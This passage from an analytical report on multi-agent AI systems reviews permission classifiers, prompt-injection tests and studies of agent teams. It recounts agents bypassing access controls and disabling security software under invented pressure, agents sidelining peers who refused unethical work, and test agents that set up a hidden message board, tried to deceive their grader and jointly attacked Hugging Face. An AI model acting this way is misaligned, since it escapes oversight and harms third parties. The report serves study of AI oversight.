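| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier may wrongly treat the request as approval for a forced push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

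The 17% estimate is uncertain. With 52 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The tests used a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so the rates may have changed. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

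The study with paid testers does not contradict this. Its planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the classifier's main weakness, judging whether a genuine instruction covers an action. The testers may also have cared less about damage than an engineer would if the database were her own company's. The study is strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence that the classifier beats an attentive reviewer.

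Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the planted actions would still have gone through. He is more worried about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier would catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a second, malicious one. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

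Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has adopted a similar design. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small model that reviews an action when neither a list of allowed commands nor a sandbox covers it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this model can open files in the workspace before it decides, because whether a script is safe to run may depend on its contents. Reading the files should help the model judge the action, but it also exposes the model to text that an attacker may have planted.

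Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It returns its reasons to the parent agent that attempted the action, which can often continue with a narrower step or a different tool. In this mode, the user is interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak mention that some enterprise customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but that figure is not directly comparable to the 7% because it measures actions rather than chats.

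A low interruption rate also doesn't show that the classifier is accurate. The 93% of chats that weren't interrupted may have contained nothing dangerous, or the classifier may have missed something dangerous in them. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases. It also ran cases repeatedly and treated split results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the policy was unclear. These are sensible tests, but Gomes and McPeak give no error rates from them.

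OpenAI's version for Codex, also called Auto-review, has a separate agent grade each request to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI says the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The same reasoning suggests that a lead agent is a poor approver of its own workers' requests, since it is trying to finish the same task.

### How a lead adds urgency or permission

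Suppose the engineer writes that it would be nice to have the closed accounts by tomorrow. The lead tells its worker that she needs them tonight and to get them from wherever they are. The lead has turned a preference into a deadline and added what looks like permission to use the live database. The worker can't check either against what she wrote.

A classifier watching only the worker would have the same problem. Anthropic explains that the lead's instruction replaces the user's message inside the worker's session, so the task appears fully authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the task before the worker starts, when it is still recognisable as the lead's choice, and can stop the worker from starting. While the worker runs, the classifier checks each action. When the worker finishes, the classifier reviews its history and report. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning for the lead,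 but the lead still receives the report.

Anthropic says that when a worker in Claude Code reports back to its lead, the report carries a header stating that any instructions or approvals in it are the worker's words and have no authority from the user. A worker therefore should not be able to tell its lead that the engineer has approved something and have that count as her approval.

*Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), by the security company Irregular, gives an example of a lead agent adding pressure. Irregular built a simulated corporate network in which the lead directed workers to research an internal wiki. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. Only one report contained the answer. A worker tried to open it, found that only administrators had access, and reported this accurately to the lead.

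The lead refused to accept the result. In messages from several runs, it claimed that "The board is FURIOUS!" and called its demands a "DIRECT ORDER". The user had not mentioned an angry board or ordered anyone to get past the restriction. In the case Irregular documents in detail, the worker then bypassed the wiki's access controls and returned the restricted information. The worker's instructions described the lead as having "high-level context of the mission", which gave the worker reason to believe that the lead knew more.

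Human instructions contributed to the escalation, though they came from whoever configured the lead agent and not from the user. The lead's standing instructions were "Do not take no for an answer!" and to have workers find creative ways around obstacles. The agents turned this general encouragement into specific claims that no human had made. Irregular wrote the instructions to resemble common practice and lists them among the contributing factors, but its shorter summary of the work attributes the escalation entirely to the interaction between agents, and not to human instruction.

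The tests do not show how often this happens. Irregular does not name the models, give the number of runs, or compare the results with those from a milder lead or a single agent under the same pressure. In another of its scenarios, a single agent running a backup server had standing instructions that called its downloads urgent and told it not to accept errors. It usually refused to continue when security software blocked a download, but in one run it disabled the software. Pressure in the prompt can therefore be enough to make an agent disable security software without a lead, which fits the effect of persistent instructions that Lee and colleagues measured in single agents. A lead can still make matters worse by renewing the pressure each time the worker reports that it cannot proceed.

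In Irregular's third scenario, one agent sometimes persuaded another to accept a false claim of permission. A malicious user asked for a social media post containing login details and claimed that management had approved it. One agent wrote the post and another had to review it. The writer had been told it could not ask the user questions and must not stop until the post was published. In most runs the reviewer refused. In some, the writer repeated the claim and argued that the decision was above both agents' rank, and the reviewer gave in even though neither agent had checked with management.

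Auto mode's check before a worker starts would not be enough in the wiki case, because the lead's first request was reasonable and the pressure came later. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier also reviews messages between agents before delivery. But the default rules allow messages between agents working together in the same session. It is therefore unclear whether the classifier would stop a follow-up in which the lead invents an order from the board, and Anthropic's published error rates do not cover such messages separately.

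### How a lead can hold a worker back

A lead can also give a worker less freedom than the lead itself has. In Claude Code, the lead can delegate a search to Explore, a worker with no tools for writing or editing files. The people who configure a worker can restrict it further, such as by giving it a short list of tools or by running a script that rejects any database command that would change data. The software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the lead's task message is carelessly written or presses the worker to go beyond them.

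In Claude Code, if the lead's session is in auto mode or a mode that skips permission prompts, the worker runs in the same mode, even if the worker's own configuration specifies a stricter one. A company that wants tighter control over the worker therefore has to restrict the worker's tools or add rules that apply to the whole session.

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system built around such limits. A supervisor assigns work to specialised workers, and in normal use the code removes any tool that does not belong to a worker's role. For example, a worker that searches the literature cannot start computationally intensive simulations of how molecules bind. The supervisor follows a plan with a limited number of steps, and after each step it decides whether to stop because it has enough information, continue, or change the plan. Human experts review the work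 at points where scientific uncertainty is high.

A Mozi worker therefore cannot expand its role just because its supervisor tells it to be creative. But Mozi also has a permissive debugging mode that gives workers every tool, so the protection depends on nobody leaving that mode on. Cao and colleagues evaluate how accurately the system coordinates biomedical tasks and whether it finds promising drug candidates, but these results do not show how many unauthorised actions the restrictions prevented.

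A lead can also escalate to a human for a worker that can't reach one. In Irregular's wiki test, the lead could have told the user that only administrators could open the report and asked whether she wanted to request access, because the worker had already given it the information it needed. It might well have done so if it had been instructed to report access restrictions instead of rejecting them.

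Auto mode makes such questions less likely, but Anthropic says that Claude still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on Claude asking. The billing engineer could tell the lead to ask her before any worker uses data from outside the test copy. The classifier treats a condition like this as a reason to block matching actions until she lifts it, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the condition exists only in the conversation, so the classifier loses it if the software drops that message when condensing a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

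## What comparisons of single agents, flat teams and hierarchies show

Irregular's wiki test had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what effect having a lead had. To learn whether a team's structure changes how its agents behave, researchers have to give the same models the same tasks and vary the structure. They might compare a flat team, in which all agents have equal status, with a single agent or with a hierarchy, in which a lead assigns the work.

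Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare single agents, flat teams and hierarchies. Most measured task success, such as whether the finished code passed its tests. One scored whether the team's output followed rules published by the model's developer. None systematically counted unauthorised actions or questions to a human, so none measured initiative directly, although some contain relevant observations. Task success is a poor substitute, because a billing team that takes the missing records from the live database might finish more often than one that asks first.

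### Ten to eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of 10 to 80 agents. Each group spent 12 hours trying to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tested five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

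The experiment also compared three prompts. The baseline told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that the choice of prompt made little difference. The games were bad under all three, with inscrutable interfaces and steep learning curves.

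This is weak evidence that hierarchy doesn't matter. Anthropic's published measures average over the three prompts, so readers can't tell whether agents with a CEO behaved differently from agents without one. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the agents took their assignments from the CEO. As described, the CEO's authority came only from the prompt, whereas a lead in Claude Code starts its workers and writes their tasks.

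The first measure was the share of pull requests that the group merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which becomes part of the product only once it is merged. The second measure, code sharing, is how much an agent works on files that other agents also write. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. Anthropic weights the other agents' share of each file by the agent's own share, which gives a score of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent can therefore make small edits to other agents' files and still score low, because those files get little weight.

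In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, or 11 to 12 per agent, and both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests they merged also fell steeply as the groups grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but their agents hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and shared files substantially.

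An agent that keeps to its own files shows a kind of restraint towards other agents, but it may still make every decision about those files without asking anyone. The experiment measured coordination but did not record how often agents asked for direction or went beyond their instructions, so it does not show how much initiative they took.

### Caution and overreach in Cursor's teams

Cursor observed something closer to a change in initiative. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes the company's attempts to run large groups of coding agents for weeks on one project. In the first design, agents of equal status used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. A lock stopped two agents from changing the file at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

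Cursor then dropped the locks, but the agents became "risk-averse", in Lin's words. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. In a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin attributes this to the lack of structure and says the agents were avoiding conflict with each other.

The longer account also mentions that Cursor gave the agents an optional tool for waiting until another agent had finished its work, and that they rarely used it. They had waited for locks because the software forced them to. The same agents were cautious about which tasks they took on, which suggests that caution about the size of a change and willingness to wait are different tendencies.

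Cursor replaced the flat team with a hierarchy, which went through several versions:

- A planner wrote the plan, and an executor assigned the parts to workers and was responsible for the result. A separate judge decided whether another round was needed. The slowest worker held up everyone else.
- The executor took over the planning as well. It had so many duties that it sometimes stopped starting workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.
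- In the final version, a root planner owns the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Workers complete single tasks on their own copies of the code and don't talk to each other.

In the final version, a worker ends its task by sending a report to the planner that requested the work, including concerns and any deviations from the assignment. Cursor used the system to build a web browser and granted it the autonomy to work without human intervention. The system made about 10 million tool calls in a week.

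The hierarchy seems to have made the group more ambitious while leaving each worker less to decide, but it didn't always keep workers on their tasks. At one stage Cursor required every commit (a saved set of code changes) to be completely correct, so one agent's small error blocked the rest. Workers left their assigned tasks to fix unrelated things, and many tried to fix the same error at once. Cursor responded by allowing a small number of errors, so that an agent could leave a fault for another to fix.

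This fits the cost-of-waiting model, because one agent's mistake held up all the others. The workers exceeded their assignments, but they were still working in a codebase that Cursor had given them to change, so they did not necessarily do anything the company would have forbidden.

Lin's accounts are an engineer's observations and include no counts of cautious or out-of-scope actions. Cursor revised its prompts and software along with the structure, and Lin says that much of the system's behaviour depends on the prompts. Behaviour also varied by model: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept working for long periods, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and hand back control. A company that changed its model and its team structure together could easily mistake an effect of the model for an effect of the structure.

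### Groups that hold back what one member knows

In another test from Anthropic's August work, being in a group made agents less effective at using what they knew. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one.

Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36% of episodes, although a single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because their discussions settled on facts that every agent already had.

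Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, where members either never mention a fact that only they hold or don't press it once a consensus has formed. The published results don't show how often each happened among the agents. In the billing team, the worker that knows why the closed accounts matter might mention it once, or not at all, and then go along with a plan to drop them. This restraint doesn't protect the engineer, who would be better off with a worker that kept objecting.

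### Questions that nobody answers

Agents can also ask each other questions and carry on without getting a reply. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The two features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing overlapping lines. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on a separate copy of the code, though it could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they had a single agent add both features.

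Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing all the work. On a smaller set of 46 evidently easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These are 2025 models, and Anthropic's game experiment suggests merging has improved a good deal since, so the measured gap is probably out of date.

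Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed run, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. In another, an agent asked which of several approaches its partner preferred and got no reply. Both agents went ahead with assumptions that may have been incompatible. The agents could message only each other, so they couldn't ask a human.

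Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner acted as though that work weren't happening. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example when questions went unanswered.

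Pairs that avoided conflicting edits sent about two planning messages per question, while other pairs sent 1.3. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a symptom of coordination problems and don't solve them. That seems right for these runs, but an unanswered question can't prevent a conflict, so the result doesn't show that asking would be useless if someone reliably answered.

It is harder to establish how often agents fail to ask at all. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a kind of failure. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that paper identifies 14 kinds of failure and draws on more than 1,600 annotated records of runs in seven multi-agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories and gives a rate of 6.8% for going ahead despite ambiguity without asking for clarification, and 1.5% for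 acting outside an assigned role.

It is unclear whose agents these percentages describe. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents them as rates in its own agents' runs, so they may not be the 2025 results. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' work against fixed rules, omits the frequencies of individual failures because the figures in the latest revision of the 2025 work differ from those in earlier drafts. Whichever agents the percentages describe, the models were older than those in Anthropic's August experiments.

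The rates also appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of all runs. The total for failures between agents, 32.3%, is exactly the sum of its six kinds. If these were shares of runs and a run could count under several kinds, the total would normally be smaller than the sum. More importantly, a catalogue of failures leaves out cases where an agent should have asked but guessed and happened to be right. For example, it might not include a worker that used the live database without permission and produced correct records. We therefore can't use the 6.8% to estimate how often agents act without asking, and there is no matching figure for single agents.

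*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the 2025 categories came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. It proposes new categories for agents that hold private information. One is "filing with a request outstanding", which appears to mean submitting work before a question has been answered. A rate for this category would be more useful here than the 6.8%, because it would distinguish agents that never ask from agents that ask but don't wait for the answer.

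### How errors spread under different designs

A lead that checks its workers' results might catch a wrong guess before another agent builds on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs. Independent agents work separately, and the software combines their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a lead assigns the work and reviews the results. Decentralised agents debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a lead, but peers also exchange some messages directly.

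The study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The researchers gave all designs the same tools and matched their computing budgets, so that a team couldn't do better just by using more computing. The table shows the averages. Its last column, calculated for this report from the success rates, divides each design's failure rate by the single agent's.

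| Design | Tasks completed | Error spread in the logs | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks increase by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply an even smaller difference for every design except the independent one.

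The error-spread figure had no statistically significant effect on success once other features of the teams were controlled for. But that test is weak. Each design has the same error-spread figure on all six benchmarks, so the analysis can barely separate the effect of spreading errors from the effects of other differences between the designs.

The lead did seem to help with some mistakes. In 8.3% of cases, centralised teams failed to use information they had already established, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But these figures cover only information the team had already found. If a lead leaves the engineer's restriction out of a worker's task, reviewing the worker's answer won't necessarily reveal the omission.

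Whether a team helped depended on the task. Centralised teams improved on the single agent by 80.8% in financial analysis, where several agents could research different parts of a question at once. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. Overhead limits larger teams too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent had to process the least text in teams of about eight, and more as teams grew beyond that.

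Anthropic's results were more favourable to groups of agents in the search for security flaws, a task that is easy to divide. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents, but roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within those directories.

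The coordinated agents chose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This doesn't necessarily show greater initiative, because the people who wrote the prompts gave them more freedom. The coordinated agents' prompt covered all 15 projects, while the independent agents had assigned locations. To show that coordination itself makes agents range more widely, an experiment would have to give both groups the same scope.

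### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured agents' conduct on 12 tasks in which harmful choices were good for business. Ten of the tasks were based on US federal enforcement cases, and in these the agents formed a consultancy that had to answer a client's request. One client asked how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profits, a problem that the lender Countrywide Financial had solved with discriminatory lending.

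The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, the agents built a news recommendation system using data in which false stories attracted more views. In the other, they built a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns were all agents, and they communicated by email. The software team had a project manager that divided the work, and its coding agents approved each other's changes. For comparison, a single agent running the same model did the whole job alone. On the consultancy tasks, the researchers gave this agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them, which makes it less likely that playing a role explains the difference between the team and the single agent.

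An automated grader scored the consultancy's proposals against principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. With Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale, while the teams scored higher on business value. Part of the single agent's ethics advantage came from refusing the task, since refusals received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduces the gap by about 22%, to 2.27 points.

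Human raters scored a sample of 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, and they also scored the teams lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42. In standard deviations, the gap was half as large for the human raters (0.87) as for the grader (1.74). The teams' conduct was probably worse, but the difference may be smaller than the grader's scores indicate.

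The effects of a refusal may matter more for human oversight than the scores. When a single agent refuses, the job stops, but when some members of the consultancy refused, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Other agents also ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, then left them out of later emails.

Shen and colleagues also blame the division of work. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Constraints tended to disappear unless somebody had written them into the subtask. On the news task, single agents added fixed safeguards, such as filters for unverified sources, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model's predictions alone in 37 of 50.

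In one team run, an agent devised a strategy that would maximise misinformation and asked a peer to approve it. The peer had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. A count of questions would make the first agent look careful because it stopped to ask, but it asked another agent, so the approval added no human judgement.

Hierarchy was not the main cause of the gap. Across 90 generated versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke or random structures, the structure made little difference. Hierarchies scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value. Simple attempts to add review steps did not close the gap.

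The model mattered far more. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between one agent and a team shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed at 0.142. Sonnet 4 had a large gap, like Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and when the researchers graded it against OpenAI's published rules, they found differences between the two in only some scenarios.

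These results show that a model can behave acceptably alone and worse in a team, but not that teams generally behave worse. The study tested no model newer than Opus 4.5. The results also don't show agents acting on their own initiative. The client had asked for a profitable plan, so a team that proposed a harmful one was following its instructions too readily.

### Where coordination raised or lowered initiative

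| Setting | What the researchers recorded | Bearing on initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's flat teams | Engineers' observations | Lower: agents chose small, safe changes |
| Cursor's workers when every commit had to be correct | Engineers' observations | Higher: agents left their assigned tasks |
| Anthropic's game-building groups | Merged work and code sharing | Not measured |
| Anthropic's group decisions | Votes for the right option | Not measured, though agents failed to act on what they knew |
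| Khatua and colleagues' coding pairs | Task success and causes of failure | Some agents went ahead without an answer, at an unknown rate |
| Kim and colleagues' team designs | Task success | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues' organisations | Conduct and business value | Not measured, though a refusal was less likely to stop the work |

Only Cursor reports that coordination changed how much initiative agents took, with less in one case and more in another. Agents in the flat team avoided large tasks because taking one on risked a conflict with other agents. Under the strict rule on commits, agents fixed each other's errors because they would otherwise have stood idle. What an agent stood to lose by acting or waiting seems to explain more than whether it had a lead, but without counts or a controlled comparison, this is only a plausible reading.

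These experiments also don't directly test whether an agent with colleagues is less likely to ask a person, because they mostly gave agents no human to consult during the work. They can show agents deferring to peers, ignoring them or getting in their way. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible tasks, it recorded hostile actions that nobody had requested, but it compared models, not team structures. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that current evaluations fail to measure how groups of agents tend to behave. He finds only two exceptions in the system cards that developers publish with new models: some basic tests of multi-agent capability for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

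## How requests from other agents come to be treated as instructions

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents would work together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other during a test and organised themselves. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to cooperate or had put any of them in charge.

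The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on the same day and covers the causes in more detail.

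The agents in the July test had even less right to assign each other work than the peers in the billing example, because they did not share a job. Yet within a day some were handing out assignments, and others were neglecting their own tasks to carry them out.

### An impossible task and a call for help

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. On some tasks the specified weakness does not lead to the flag, so an agent that follows the instructions cannot succeed. The test's developers had not intended this and estimate it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs.

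OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The two figures can both be right because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so a model could pass a task that was impossible to solve as intended.

Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents later discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

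Agents with an impossible task searched widely for another way to pass. Each ran in its own sandbox, but all of them could install software from one shared internal service, which showed traces of what other agents had been installing. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, so there were many traces to notice.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task could not be done. It had also noticed that it could leave text in the shared service where other agents would see it. It posted a short message that named its task, described the problem in two words and asked for ideas. A human outsider would have struggled to understand the message, but the agents that found it understood it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or a similar model working on similar problems. Three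 hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents had started a similar board earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. In late June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

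OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after heavy agent traffic brought it down, and the rebuild erased the messages. When tests resumed on 7 July, the agents started with an empty board, but the model behind most of them had been trained while the earlier board existed.

### From requests to assignments

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same impossible task arrived. It had a much larger budget, so it could keep working longer, and it asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of findings. The newcomer, which the other agents usually called PHASEONE, became the most active organiser over the next two days. Nobody had appointed it, and it seems to have gained this role because it had the notes, had time left and was willing to give out work.

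The agents had a lot of work to give out because they misunderstood how they would be graded. They had quickly found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how each flag had been obtained. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the grader about this, although OpenAI's version did not check it and they could have passed by submitting their answers.

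The agents all believed they had this problem, whatever their individual tasks, so they had a reason to divide the labour. PHASEONE complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to around 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE.

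With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even at 48%, most agents would be outside PHASEONE's chain of delegation, and about nine in ten assignments came from someone else. PHASEONE was a prominent coordinator, but it had a much smaller role than the lead in the billing example.

Most of the messages and files were not orders. The table shows those from 7 to 13 July that could be classified, with shares calculated from the published counts.

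| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The 5% figure for coordination is probably too low, because the classification relies on the label at the start of each message, and an order on this board could be labelled as a reply. One of the PHASEONE assignments that Wijk and colleagues quote is labelled this way.

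The best evidence that assignments influenced agents comes from agents that put their own tasks at risk. Some of the group's experiments could destroy the run of the agent that carried them out. PHASEONE assigned long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It seems to have run the experiment, although the investigators could not confirm this.

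The volunteers acted only partly out of obedience. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer in the wrong way, so they thought their own chances were close to zero. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group, then reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were so poor. Agents with something to lose could be more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

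### How the group turned on Hugging Face

PHASEONE10841 had suggested early on that Hugging Face might hold useful data, and posted a message about getting access. On 10 July another agent took this up, apparently on an assignment from a third. It found working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data they should not have. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped their other work to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 broke further into Hugging Face's systems and started assigning other agents to different parts of the attack.

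A question about a dataset led the agents to search for credentials. The credentials gave them a reason to look for weaknesses, and once they found one, hundreds of agents had something to work on. An agent that arrived late found an operation already in progress, with roles to fill, so it did not have to decide whether attacking a company was a good idea. One such agent reasoned that it urgently needed to join the current team.

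Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack. That count covers agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. The overall share is lower, at about 700 of 1,200, because many of the 1,200 had reached the end of their budgets before 11 July.

JAN183411 quickly gained standing among the other agents. When it asked them to hold off while it prepared its next step, one agent reasoned, in a passage quoted by OpenAI, that it had to respect the hold, wait for a "GO" and ask permission. No one had given JAN183411 any authority, but it was now deciding when others could act.

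The agents' own rules played no part in ending the attack. Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents needed rules because they shared tools and files and kept interfering with each other's work. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a shared item, which others were not supposed to change. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block a proposed action. These signals work like approval gates, except that another agent gives the approval and the software doesn't enforce it.

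The agents often followed these rules fairly carefully. In one case, a file that a team had prepared for one of its schemes disappeared, and its owner, an agent called B, did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to overrule B. D tested the copy in the meantime, then looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited a while before stepping in. D announced a countdown, and when nobody vetoed the move, it put the copy in place. When B came back, it thanked D and agreed not to make changes itself.

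D's behavior largely fit the cost-of-waiting model's recommendations, and it would have been considerate on a human team. But the file was part of a plan to cheat, and D looked for consent only from its peers.

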